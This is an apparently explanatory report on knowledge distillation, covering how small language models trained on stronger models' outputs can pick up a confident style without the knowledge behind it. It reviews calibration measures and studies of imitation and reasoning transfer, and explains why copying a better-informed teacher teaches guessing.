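# Honesty risks when small language models are trained on the outputs of stronger ones

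## How is a small model trained on a stronger one, and what would make it honest?

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software around it picks one. Large models do this well but are expensive to run, so developers often train a smaller model (the student) to reproduce what a larger one (the teacher) does. This is called knowledge distillation. The student is cheaper to run and often small enough for a company to keep on its own machines.

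Distillation also poses a risk to honesty. The student trains on a stronger model's confident statements of fact, and it may learn to sound confident without acquiring the knowledge behind them. The size of the risk depends partly on the training method, because methods differ in how much of the teacher's uncertainty they pass on to the student.

### Three training methods

Output distillation needs only the teacher's answers. A developer collects prompts, has the teacher answer them, and trains the student to predict each answer token by token. The loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is the cross-entropy on the teacher's text:

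$$L_{\text{output}} = -\sum_{t} \log p_S(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_t$ is the teacher's token at position $t$, $y_{<t}$ is everything before it, and $p_S$ is the student's probability. The loss is large where the student gives the teacher's next token a low probability. In *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (2016), Kim and Rush train a teacher, search for a high-probability output for each training input, and then train the student on those outputs. Anyone with ordinary access to a chatbot can also train a student on its outputs. If the chatbot is proprietary, the student is called an imitation model.

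Training a student on one answer per question hides how uncertain the teacher was about that question. Cui and Pei (2026), in *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?*, write down the loss that a developer would ideally use, which sums over every possible answer and weights each by the teacher's probability of giving it. Nobody can compute that sum, so standard practice samples one answer and uses it instead. Suppose the question is a minor painter's year of birth, and the teacher puts 0.7 on 1912 and 0.3 on 1921. If the sampled answer is "1912", the student's loss keeps falling until it puts all its probability there. Sampling the same question many times would give the student a 70/30 mix, but a single sample of "1912" doesn't show that the teacher gave 1921 any probability.

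Logit distillation hands the doubt over directly. The student trains to match the teacher's whole distribution over next tokens, usually by minimising the forward Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p_T \,\|\, p_S) = \sum_{a} p_T(a)\,\log\frac{p_T(a)}{p_S(a)}$$

The sum runs over every token $a$ in the vocabulary, and the loss averages it over positions in the text. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, point out that this differs from a cross-entropy against the teacher's probabilities only by a constant, so minimising either gives the same student. In the painter example, the loss is lowest when the student's probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3. The developer needs the teacher's probabilities and normally a shared vocabulary, which in practice means holding the teacher's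 weights or getting the probabilities from an owner who exposes them.

Both methods usually train the student on text it did not write. In use, though, a student continues from its own words, and an early slip can take it to places the teacher's text never went. On-policy distillation deals with this by having the student write the text while the teacher scores it token by token. In Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, a post from an AI company, the comparison is with chess: output distillation is like watching a grandmaster, whose positions a novice rarely reaches, while the on-policy version is like having a coach grade each of your own moves. The loss there is the reverse KL divergence, with the two models swapped:

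$$D_{\text{KL}}(p_S \,\|\, p_T) = \sum_{a} p_S(a)\,\log\frac{p_S(a)}{p_T(a)}$$

Thinking Machines estimate the reverse KL divergence between student and teacher from the sampled token alone, as $\log p_S(y_t) - \log p_T(y_t)$, where $p_S$ is the student's probability and $p_T$ the teacher's. This takes one pass through the teacher and requires its log-probabilities on the student's tokens, but not its full distribution. The teacher's text alone is not enough. The method also uses less compute than reinforcement learning. Their post quotes figures from Qwen3's developers, in which on-policy distillation reached 74.4% on a competition mathematics test with 1,800 GPU hours, while reinforcement learning reached 67.6% with 17,920.

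The source of the training text and the direction of the divergence are separate choices. Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023) describe a method in *On-policy Distillation of Language Models* that mixes fixed text with student-generated text in any proportion and works with either divergence. The direction matters most when the student is too small to match its teacher. Forward KL penalises the student for missing any output to which the teacher gives probability, so a small student spreads its own probability thinly and puts some of it on tokens that the teacher rates as very unlikely. Agarwal and colleagues name hallucination as one possible result. Reverse KL pushes the student to concentrate on an output the teacher rates highly and drop the alternatives. If the teacher gave two dates equal probability, a small student trained this way could become more certain of one date than its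 teacher is.

None of these losses measures whether a statement is true. Thinking Machines give an example in which a student gets a trick question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan wrong because it treats the question as plain arithmetic. The teacher's scores penalise the tokens where the reasoning went wrong, but they put almost no penalty on the wrong final answer, because it is predictable from the preceding text. *Distillation Traps and Guards* (Zhan, Jing and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a teacher's scores favoured a wrong attempt over a right one at the same question. With a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 teacher and a 1.7-billion-parameter student, this happened on 35% to 38% of prompts in two sets of mathematics problems and on 66% in SuperGPQA, a test of general knowledge. Larger teachers did only slightly better.

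On-policy scoring may also fail to teach a student to say "I don't know". Song and Zheng explain that a penalty on one sampled token mostly raises the probability of other tokens that were already likely. If a student answers with a wrong date and gives almost no probability to admitting ignorance, the penalty will tend to push it towards a different date.

### What a stronger teacher has

A stronger model can have two advantages over a small one, more knowledge and better reasoning, and they behave differently in distillation. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes knowledge retrieval, which is recalling a fact with little or no transformation, from reasoning, which is deriving something by inference, calculation or comparison. Most tasks need some of both.

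Small models have room for fewer facts than large ones. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) put about 1,400 factual questions of increasing obscurity to 93 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), ranging from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. The share of correct answers rose with the logarithm of model size, which explained 91% of the variation. Newer models recalled no measurably more than older models of the same size, although small models have improved quickly on reasoning benchmarks. Li's explanation is that a model has to store a fact such as the founding year of a student hacking contest, because it cannot work the fact out from anything else. Estimates of storage capacity are roughly two to four bits per parameter.

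Reasoning can be compressed into a small model much further than factual knowledge can. VibeThinker-3B, a three-billion-parameter model, was trained first on solutions sampled from stronger teachers and then with reinforcement learning. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *VibeThinker-3B* that it scored 94.3 on the 2026 AIME mathematics competition, level with the 94.2 of DeepSeek V3.2, a model more than two hundred times its size. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it scored 70.2 against DeepSeek's 82.4. GPQA-Diamond tests reasoning as well as recall, so the gap can't be attributed to missing facts alone, but it is consistent with Li's results. Wang and colleagues found a weaker version of the pattern across 16 open-weight models, with knowledge scores rising more consistently with size than reasoning scores did. They caution that larger models also differ in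 their data and tuning.

A small student model can come close to its teacher's methods while knowing far less. A knowledge mismatch occurs when the teacher's answers rely on facts the student does not know. This mismatch is easy to miss because good reasoning and fluent prose make the student look like its teacher on many tests.

### Accuracy, hallucination and honesty

Accuracy is the share of questions a model answers correctly. A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement presented as fact. In Li's example from May 2024, GPT-4o had learned that a hacking contest existed but invented names for its challenges when asked about it. Accuracy does not distinguish hallucinations from abstentions (declining to answer, for example by saying "I don't know"), because neither counts as correct. Two models can each get 60 questions right out of 100 even if one abstains on the other 40 and the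 other makes up answers.

In the sense that matters for distillation, a model is honest when its assertions and expressed certainty match what it has grounds to believe. Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, use nearly the same definition, and they infer that a model can be usually right but dishonest, or sometimes wrong but honest. Their test has 3,000 questions chosen to be beyond a model's knowledge, about invented entities, events after its training data ended, very obscure facts, and details missing from a supplied document. They classify each reply as an abstention, a hedged answer, an unqualified right answer or an unqualified wrong answer. Across 14 models, the composite score ranged from 0.31 to 0.81, although nearly all of them could find an answer in a document that contained it. A model that declined every question would get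 full marks on the two measures of restraint, so a high score on those may reflect blanket caution as much as good judgement.

Other researchers define honesty more narrowly. In *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a model is dishonest when it contradicts its own belief, which the test elicits with a separate prompt. Larger models were more accurate but, by this standard, no more honest. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) likewise limits dishonesty to statements that a system "believes" are false, and classifies falsehoods that the system assesses as true as incompetence. A student that produces a birth year with no basis fits neither definition, since it has no settled belief to contradict or to be mistaken about. MASK records such cases separately and does not count them as lies.

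There is some merit to the objection that an unsupported guess is a failure of competence, and that calling it dishonest stretches the word. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) shows that the honesty of an answer depends heavily on what the question means. A bare "1912" from an unsure model is an honest reply to "when was she born?" if the question means "what is your best guess?", but not if it means "is there a year you believe to be right?" People who ask an assistant factual questions usually mean the second, and they read a flat answer accordingly. *Prioritization First, Principles Second* (2025) calls the wider definition epistemic honesty, which covers openness about the limits of knowledge, apart from the model's conduct towards the user. Distillation puts this kind of honesty at risk, even without any intent to deceive.

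A workable measure of a model's "grounds to believe" an answer is how often it gets the question right. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) sets the target that a model's confidence on each question should equal its expected accuracy on that question, estimated by sampling several answers and counting how many are right. If a student gives the correct year in four tries out of ten, its honest confidence is about 40%. The teacher might be right nineteen times out of twenty on the same question, so the same sentence can be honest from the teacher and dishonest from the student.

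### Measuring calibration

Calibration is the agreement between how confident a model is and how often it is right: of all the answers it gives at 90% confidence, 90% should be correct. The confidence may come from the model's token probabilities, or it may be verbalised, meaning that the model states a level of certainty in its answer. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, describe the two standard measures. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts $n$ answers into bins $B_m$ by confidence, takes the distance between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages those distances, weighting each bin by its size:

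$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

The Brier score is the mean squared distance between each confidence $c_i$ and the outcome $Y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}(c_i - Y_i)^2$$

Lower is better for both. The overconfidence gap is mean confidence minus accuracy, so a positive gap means too much confidence.

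If ten answers each have 90% confidence and six are right, all ten fall in one bin, so the ECE is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.30 and the overconfidence gap is +0.30. Each right answer adds 0.01 to the Brier sum and each wrong one adds 0.81, for a total of 3.30 and an average of 0.33. The table compares this with two other ways of assigning confidence to the same ten answers.

| Confidence | ECE | Brier score | Overconfidence gap |
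|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on all ten | 0.30 | 0.33 | +0.30 |
| 60% on all ten | 0 | 0.24 | 0 |
| 90% on the six right, 10% on the four wrong | 0.10 | 0.01 | −0.02 |

Stating 60% confidence for every answer is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The last row has a worse ECE but is far more useful, and only the Brier score reflects that. The overconfidence gap can also mislead, because overconfidence on some questions can cancel underconfidence on others. ECE varies with the number and width of the bins, as Lin and colleagues warn, enough to change which method looks best. Ten answers is a very small sample, although a model that was right 90% of the time would get six or fewer right only about 1.3% of the time.

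### Calibrated probabilities, confident prose

All of these measures need a number, but readers usually see only the wording. A confident register is wording that signals certainty through flat assertion, tidy structure and a lack of hedging. A model can write this way even when its probabilities are quite modest.

Suppose the model's token probabilities put 0.6 on its chosen answer to each of the ten questions, and six answers are right. Judged by those probabilities, the model belongs in the table's middle row, with an ECE of zero. But it writes ten plain statements like "She was born in 1912", because the software picked the most likely token and discarded the 0.6. A reader who takes a plain statement to be about 90% certain is in effect in the top row, and will be wrong about four of the ten painters without any warning.

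Token probabilities are an awkward guide to what a model believes. Lin and colleagues note that "Paris" and "It's Paris" mean the same thing, but a model can split its probability between them even when it has no doubt about the city. They also cite a proof by Kalai and Vempala that a language model calibrated on its training text must hallucinate at some minimum rate about facts that appear there only once. A well-calibrated model can therefore still make false statements, though its probabilities can help show where they are likely.

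For this reason Şenol and colleagues judge wording and confidence separately. They label a reply as hedged or unqualified from its text, and ask the model in another turn to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. Output distillation trains the student on the teacher's text alone. A teacher with a confidence of 0.97 and a student with a confidence of 0.6 would both write "She was born in 1912", and the cross-entropy loss rewards the student for that sentence regardless of its confidence.

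## Does imitating a stronger model transfer its ability or only its style?

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) concluded that models trained to imitate ChatGPT had learned its style without its factual accuracy. Many developers in early 2023 had thought that a small model trained on a chatbot's answers would take on most of the chatbot's ability. People had posted tens of thousands of ChatGPT conversations online, and projects such as Vicuna fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA models on them. Vicuna's developers put the result at 90% of ChatGPT's quality. The models tested in the paper are now obsolete. Its conclusion has held up fairly well for broad factual knowledge, but reasoning has turned out to transfer much better than the 2023 results suggested.

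### The 2023 experiment

Gudibande and colleagues started with GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and LLaMA with 7 billion and 13 billion. These were base models, which had learned to predict text but not to act as an assistant. They fine-tuned the models on between 0.3 million and 150 million tokens of imitation data from two kinds of dataset. The broad one combined about 50,000 conversations that users had shared, 27,000 ChatGPT answers from a research collection and 10,000 exchanges with Discord bots, on topics from market research to fantasy world-building. The narrow one held 6,000 short factual questions and answers that ChatGPT wrote in the style of Natural Questions, a benchmark of questions about subjects found in Wikipedia.

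About 70 crowd workers then compared the broad students' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which model wrote each answer. Three workers judged each pair, and the majority decided the result. GPT-4 made the same comparisons. The researchers also ran automatic tests of factual recall, exam knowledge and programming.

The workers judged about 70% of the best student's answers to be at least as good as ChatGPT's. Broad imitation did not improve on the base models' scores on any automatic benchmark, and some scores fell. The table gives the percentage of Natural Questions that each model answered correctly; ChatGPT's was 31%.

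| Base model | Before imitation | After broad imitation | After narrow imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |

Training on more imitation data helped little. Human ratings levelled off quickly as the dataset grew, and ratings from GPT-4 stayed roughly flat. Using a larger base model improved both the ratings and the benchmark scores.

The students' style changed far more than their knowledge. GPT-4 judged 57% of the base LLaMA model's outputs to have an authoritative tone. The figure rose to 99% after training on 20 million tokens of imitation data, the smallest of the three amounts compared, and was 98% after 150 million, the same as ChatGPT's. Layout took more data to learn. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the base model also did so 13% of the time, the student trained on 20 million tokens 50%, and the student trained on 150 million tokens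 81%. A second sample from ChatGPT matched the first 83% of the time.

The students also learned to refuse requests as ChatGPT does, and their output became less toxic, so output distillation can teach a model to decline. But unlike a refusal to write something offensive, which depends on the request, an honest "I don't know" depends on what the student itself knows. ChatGPT's text contains no information about that.

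### Why the raters missed the errors

One of the prompts asked how actor-critic methods improve on REINFORCE. Both are ways of training a program by trial and error. REINFORCE makes an action more likely if high rewards followed it. Rewards vary a lot between attempts, partly by luck, so this signal is noisy. Actor-critic methods add a second network, the critic, which estimates the reward to expect in a given situation. The actor, which chooses the actions, then learns from the difference between the actual reward and the estimate, which reduces the noise. ChatGPT's answer explained this and was mostly correct.

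The imitation model's answer had the same layout, with an opening overview, a list of differences and a closing summary. It stated that actor-critic methods use a single critic, whereas REINFORCE uses a separate critic for each action. Standard REINFORCE has no critic. The answer also stated that actor-critic methods learn the policy and the actor at the same time, although the actor is the policy. Gudibande and colleagues judged the whole answer wrong.

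Anyone who had studied reinforcement learning would notice the problem at the first item in the list. A crowd worker without that background saw two fluent answers with similar vocabulary and would have had to learn some of the subject to tell them apart. The researchers had already left out programming prompts because crowd workers could not review them reliably, but many other prompts evidently needed expertise too. The high ratings reflected a real improvement, since the students stayed on task while the base models often failed to follow instructions at all, but they weren't evidence that the students knew what ChatGPT knew.

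GPT-4's ratings showed the same pattern as the crowd workers', favoring ChatGPT only slightly more. Lack of expertise is a less convincing explanation here, because GPT-4's training would have covered many of the facts that the workers didn't know. Gudibande and colleagues suggest that model judges may share some human biases. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) examined this by having a language model rewrite answers in a different style, for instance more concisely or with a smaller vocabulary, while keeping the meaning and any factual errors. It concluded that style affects model judges' ratings more than substance does. A developer who picks the student model with the best chat ratings may therefore be selecting for a confident tone.

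### Limits of the 2023 result

Gudibande and colleagues name several possible confounders. They did not know what was in ChatGPT's training data, which may have included some of the test questions and so inflated its scores. They only fine-tuned student models on ChatGPT's outputs, but a developer could also use the stronger model for feedback in reinforcement learning. They also used simple methods to collect data, and choosing prompts more carefully might have achieved more with the same number of tokens.

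The drop from 17 to 10 on Natural Questions is also hard to interpret because of how answers are scored. An answer must exactly match a reference answer to count, so a student that has learned to chat can lose marks by putting the right name in a longer sentence. The 7B student may therefore not have forgotten anything. The researchers attribute the falling scores to a tension between conversational training data and the benchmarks. Format is a weaker explanation for the lack of progress on the exam questions, which were multiple choice.

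The same caution applies to the success of narrow imitation, because 6,000 generated questions can include only a small part of what the benchmark covers. The students probably gained mostly by learning to answer briefly and to retrieve facts that LLaMA had already stored. This fits Gudibande and colleagues' view that fine-tuning in general mainly teaches a model to extract knowledge it acquired earlier. They add that copying a better-informed model may train the student to guess.

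### Students that learned to reason

Much better results for imitation came in January 2025 from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a very large model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. It was trained mainly by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers software can check. DeepSeek used this model to produce 800,000 training samples and fine-tuned six open-weight Qwen and Llama models on them. The six models had between 1.5 billion and 70 billion parameters. This was output distillation, as in 2023, with no reinforcement learning afterwards.

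The table compares three of the Qwen students with their teacher and with GPT-4o, a leading 2024 chatbot that does not reason at length. The tests are AIME (mathematics), GPQA Diamond (science) and LiveCodeBench (programming). Scores are the percentage of problems solved on the first attempt.

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 9.3 | 49.9 | 32.9 |
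| Student, 1.5B | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Student, 7B | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Student, 32B | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

Style can't account for the AIME scores, because each answer is a number and is graded only on whether it is correct. DeepSeek also trained a 32B Qwen model directly with reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps. That model scored 47.0 on AIME, far below the 72.6 of the student trained on R1's solutions.

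The smallest student scored three times as high as GPT-4o in the mathematics competition but well below it on science and programming. DeepSeek tested the students only on mathematics, science and code. R1 scored 30.1 on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, but DeepSeek reported no such score for the students. The results are therefore strong evidence that mathematical reasoning transfers, but almost no evidence about whether broad factual knowledge does. A later evaluation, *Quantifying the Capability Boundary of DeepSeek Models* (2025), compared models before and after distillation on 27 kinds of task and also found the largest gains in complex mathematical computation, averaging 62.86%.

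In *Enhancing Reasoning Capabilities in SLMs with Reward Guided Dataset Distillation*, Padarha (2025) trained a 1.5B Qwen model on the outputs of a 7B one, and the student improved much more in mathematics than on a broader test of knowledge. The teacher wrote eight answers to each training question, a set of rules scored them for correctness, length and format, and the student learned more from the better ones. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the student rose from 42.5% to 91.5%, passing the teacher's 88.6%. On MMLU-Pro, which covers many subjects and draws more on knowledge, it rose from 15.9% to 23.6%, against the teacher's 37.5%. Plain output distillation did better on MMLU-Pro, raising the student to 30.1%. Some of that considerable gain may come from learning the format, because the student had trained on questions from the same benchmark.

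### New knowledge or better use of old knowledge?

Even in mathematics, a student might improve either by learning something new or by making better use of what it already has. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, tried to separate the two. They distinguish accuracy, the average chance of solving a problem in one attempt, from capability, the average chance of solving it at least once in $k$ attempts. If $p_i$ is the chance of solving problem $i$ in one attempt and there are $N$ problems, then:

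$$\text{Cap}_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(1-(1-p_i)^k\bigr)$$

A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt will almost always fail the first time, but has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. The chance of solving a problem at least once in $k$ attempts, when $k$ is large, is therefore a rough measure of what the model could do if it were more reliable.

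Kim and colleagues trained a 1.5B Qwen mathematics model on correct solutions from QwQ-32B, a stronger reasoning model. They used only problems that the small model had already solved at least once in 256 attempts, so the solutions should have taught it better habits but no new knowledge. Its accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark rose from 60% to 68%. When both models were given many attempts at each problem, however, the base model caught up. The trained model also became worse at some of the hardest problems, failing all 256 attempts on seven of the 18 that the base model had solved between one and four times in 256.

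DeepSeek's 1.5B student, which started from the same base model, improved on both measures. It solved 70.0% of the 2025 AIME problems within 256 attempts, against 56.7% for the base model. Kim and colleagues conclude that distillation extends capability only when it brings in new knowledge, which the 800,000 samples from R1 probably did. Their evidence is suggestive at best. The AIME difference is only four problems out of 30, although MATH-500 showed a similar pattern. DeepSeek's student also had a different teacher and at least 26 times as many examples, and either could explain the gain. If the conclusion is right, output distillation does transfer some knowledge, given a very large dataset in one field.

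### Does the student copy the teacher's reasoning?

A student may get better answers without reasoning the way its teacher does. Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, trained students of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and tested them on 19 tasks. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, distillation raised the average mathematics score of a 0.5B Qwen student by 10.4% and that of a 7B student by 0.2%. They also measured fidelity, meaning how closely the student's written reasoning matched the teacher's. On six sets of mathematics problems, the correlations between fidelity and accuracy ranged from −0.25 to 0.01, and none was statistically significant.

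This result is weaker evidence than it may seem that students fail to learn their teacher's methods. The fidelity score counts overlapping sequences of words, and two people can solve an equation the same way but describe it differently. Ramesh and colleagues also tried a measure of similarity in meaning, which gave nearly the same ranking, but a text can be similar in meaning to another and still contain a wrong step. Their result does show that close imitation of the teacher's wording is a poor guide to whether the student has learned to solve the problems.

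Students can copy a stronger model's wording. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) counted words in AIME solutions and found that a student trained on R1's outputs used logical connectors and human-sounding expressions about as often as R1 did. Some of this style may help with reasoning. R1 often writes "wait" when it goes back to check a step, and a student that picks up the word may pick up the checking too. But Kim and colleagues found that reinforcement learning made their small models more accurate while reducing their use of such words, so the words alone are not a reliable sign of good reasoning.

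Sometimes the student learns the stronger model's style but little of its ability. *Marco-o1 v2* (2025) describes small distilled models that repeat themselves and keep reconsidering until they reach the length limit without giving a final answer. *ReJump* (2025) reports that distilled models explore and verify more than their base models, but also overthink and lose track of earlier steps more often. That can make them worse than the base model on MATH-500 but better at the Game of 24, a number puzzle in which trying many combinations helps.

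*Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (2026) compared the amount of reasoning that models used on different problems with the time people took to solve them. The average correlation was 0.53 for base models and significantly lower for distilled models. The distilled models' pattern also resembled that of their teacher, R1, slightly less than the base models' pattern did, but this difference was not statistically significant. These results don't mean the students are less accurate, since a model can solve problems well without using more reasoning on the ones that take people longer. They do suggest that a student can learn to write reasoning as long as R1's without learning which problems need it.

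### When a borrowed style lowers ability

Training on another model's text can also make a student worse at things it could already do. In experiments from 2026, researchers trained Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek students on other models' answers to ordinary chat requests, then tested the students on unrelated benchmarks, using 200 problems from each. The students mostly kept their scores on instruction following and on multiple-choice questions with one-letter answers, but some became much worse at mathematics problems that need long reasoning. Qwen students lost ability even when the teacher was stronger than they were, so copying a weak model's mistakes can't be the whole explanation.

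The researchers think that the students had adopted a style of reasoning they were bad at using. When a damaged student was trained briefly on chat answers it had written before the experiment, its mathematics scores usually recovered quickly, even though the answers were unrelated to the test problems. A student can't relearn competition mathematics from a few casual chats, so most of the ability must still have been there. In another test, the researchers gave half the training examples one label and half another, and used the other model's text under only one label. The student got worse at mathematics only when that label appeared in the prompt. The researchers consider each piece of evidence weak alone but find the combination convincing.

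These results make a falling benchmark score after imitation weaker evidence of lost knowledge. They don't directly explain the 2023 Natural Questions results, because students still did well on questions with short answers. But they may help explain why R1's students did so well. Those students saw hundreds of thousands of samples in R1's style, many of them full solutions, so they had plenty of opportunity to learn to reason in that style. A student trained on a chatbot's small talk learns the chatbot's style but doesn't practice solving problems in it.

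### Why facts transfer poorly

Broad factual knowledge is the clearest exception to the success of distillation, even when the student learns from the teacher's probabilities. In *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall*, He, Yen and colleagues (2026) added logit distillation to the training of one-billion-parameter students on ordinary text such as web pages and Wikipedia. When they trained the student from scratch, a moderate amount of distillation improved both reasoning and factual recall. In mid-training, a later stage in which an already trained model continues training on a smaller, carefully chosen collection of text, distillation still improved reasoning, but no distillation setting beat ordinary training on factual recall.

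Their explanation starts from the teacher's uncertainty. The teachers were confident about the next token in mathematics and instructions, but much less so in general text. Before mid-training began, the student had already learned 67% of the facts its teacher was most certain about, but only 5% of those the teacher was least certain about. The teacher therefore gave little help with most of the facts the student still had to learn.

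A small calculation shows how the teacher can get in the way. Suppose a web page gives a painter's year of birth as 1912, and treat the year as one token. The student gives it a probability of 0.05 and the teacher 0.10. Ordinary training raises the student's score for "1912" with a force equal to the distance from certainty:

$$1 - 0.05 = 0.95$$

If the loss gives equal weight to the text and to the teacher, the force is:

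$$0.5 \times (1 - 0.05) + 0.5 \times (0.10 - 0.05) = 0.50$$

The teacher's uncertainty has roughly halved the effect of reading the correct answer. For the facts on which the teacher was least certain, He and colleagues measured about the same reduction. This uncertainty helps with honesty because it makes the student less likely to become confident about a year it has seen once, but it also slows the student's learning of true facts.

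He and colleagues proposed using the teacher's probabilities only for tokens where the teacher is confident and learning from the text itself everywhere else. With a 7B teacher, this raised reasoning scores by 71% over ordinary training and lowered factual recall by one percentage point. The drop in recall disappeared after the usual tuning into an assistant. This remedy requires documents that contain the facts, whereas an imitation model gets only what the teacher writes.

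### The amount of data and the strength of the base model

How much data a student model needs depends on what it is supposed to learn. *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (2025) surveys reasoning-distillation datasets of 1,000 to 3.2 million examples. Training on the smallest was enough for s1-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, to beat OpenAI's o1-preview by up to 27% on competition mathematics. A thousand worked solutions can't contain much mathematics that a model of that size hasn't already seen, but it can learn from them how to approach a problem and apply the same procedure to thousands of others.

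Most facts have to be learned one at a time, because knowing one painter's year of birth doesn't help with the next painter's. Gudibande and colleagues note that their imitation data was about a thousand times smaller than a base model's training text. They think that matching ChatGPT broadly would take a dataset much closer in size to that text, and they doubt that collecting one is feasible. Even with that much data, a small student would have limited room to store the facts. The variety of the data also matters. *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation* found that students trained repeatedly on one fixed set of examples began to exploit their teacher's flaws, moving closer to the teacher and further from the correct distribution that the teacher only approximated. Fresh or more diverse examples largely prevented this.

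The base model sets much of the limit on what imitation can achieve. In one of Kim and colleagues' experiments, the teacher was a copy of the student further trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, so the two had nearly the same knowledge. Training on the teacher's correct solutions raised the student's score on new problems from 62.6% to 74.2%, compared with the teacher's 74.8%. Training on its own correct solutions raised it to only 63.4%. Imitation here transferred nearly all of the teacher's advantage, which lay in how it used its knowledge.

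A larger teacher does not always produce a better small student. Ramesh and colleagues found that a 1.5B Qwen student performed best with a 7B teacher and worse with a 14B one. For factual questions, Gudibande and colleagues concluded that developers would gain more from a stronger base model than from training on more of ChatGPT's answers. Later evidence supports that advice for broad knowledge. In mathematics and other fields with checkable answers, training on good worked solutions can greatly improve a small model, but the model may then present invented facts, such as dates, as fluently as correct proofs.

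## Why would copying a better-informed teacher train a student to guess?

A student that copies its teacher's answers also copies the teacher's decisions about when to answer. Those decisions depend on what the teacher knows, so a student that knows less will learn to answer questions it should decline. The AI researcher Leo Gao made this argument in 2021 about models that imitate human experts. In April 2023 John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, applied it to factual questions in a talk at Berkeley, and the computer scientist Yoav Goldberg explained what it meant for models trained on GPT outputs. Experiments have since supported the main prediction in small models. A related finding, that learning new facts makes a model worse at recalling old ones, probably has a partly different cause.

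### How a missing fact becomes a confident answer

Gao was writing about behaviour cloning, which means training a model to reproduce an expert's recorded actions. Output distillation is behaviour cloning with the teacher as the expert. An expert who lacks some information can stop and ask for it, and a model trained on the records learns to ask as often as the expert did. If the model has less information than the expert, it needs to ask more often than that, so it sometimes has to act without information it needs.

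A short derivation shows what the model does instead. Let $q$ be a question, $k$ the fact that answers it, and $y$ the text of a reply. The teacher knows $k$ and writes $y$ with probability $P(y \mid q,k)$. The student doesn't know $k$, so it can only treat the question like others that look similar to it, among which each value of $k$ occurs with probability $P(k)$. The cross-entropy loss over those questions is lowest when the student gives each reply the probability with which the teacher writes it:

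$$P(y \mid q) = \sum_{k} P(y \mid q,k)\,P(k)$$

Sampling from this sum is equivalent to picking a value of $k$ at random according to $P(k)$, then writing what the teacher would have written after observing that value. A student that imitates the teacher as well as possible therefore makes up the missing fact and writes as if it were known.

Suppose the student can narrow a minor painter's year of birth to ten years, all equally likely, and the teacher always writes "She was born in" followed by the right year. The student's loss is lowest when it gives a probability of 0.1 to a statement that she was born in each of the ten years, and none to "I don't know", because the teacher never writes that. If the student moved half its probability to "I don't know", its average loss would rise from $-\ln 0.1 = 2.30$ to $-\ln 0.05 = 3.00$, so training removes this honest reply.

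The student's token probabilities are calibrated, as with the ten painters earlier, and only the sentence is overconfident. Gao stressed that nothing in the output shows when a guess has filled a gap.

The same thing can happen when the expert has better skills rather than more facts. In Gao's example, an expert who is good at mental arithmetic rarely uses a calculator. A model that copies the expert will use it just as rarely and so make mistakes, even though both are given the same problem. By the same logic, a student trained on a stronger model's reasoning might skip checks that the teacher didn't need but the student does.

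### From human experts to chatbots

According to The Decoder, an AI news site, Schulman described a language model as containing a kind of graph of facts from its original training, and fine-tuning as teaching it a function that turns those facts into answers. If the training data give "Sci-Fi" as the genre of *Star Wars* and the model already has that fact, it learns to report facts it has. If they give "Solo" as the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo and the model's original training didn't include that name, it learns to produce a title anyway. Both training answers are correct, but whether they encourage guessing depends on which facts the model already had, and the people who write training data usually can't see that.

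Schulman predicted that training small models on ChatGPT's output, an approach similar to the one used for Alpaca in 2023, would teach them to hallucinate more often. He was hopeful that this could be fixed by using training examples to show a model how to express doubt, then reinforcement learning to teach it when to do so.

Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, limited the argument to questions that a model must answer from its own knowledge. Summarising a supplied text or writing a story doesn't raise the same difficulty. He argued that a model trained on an answer it doesn't know might memorise that one answer, which he considered harmless but not very useful. It might instead generalise, as developers normally want, but in this case that means learning to make things up.

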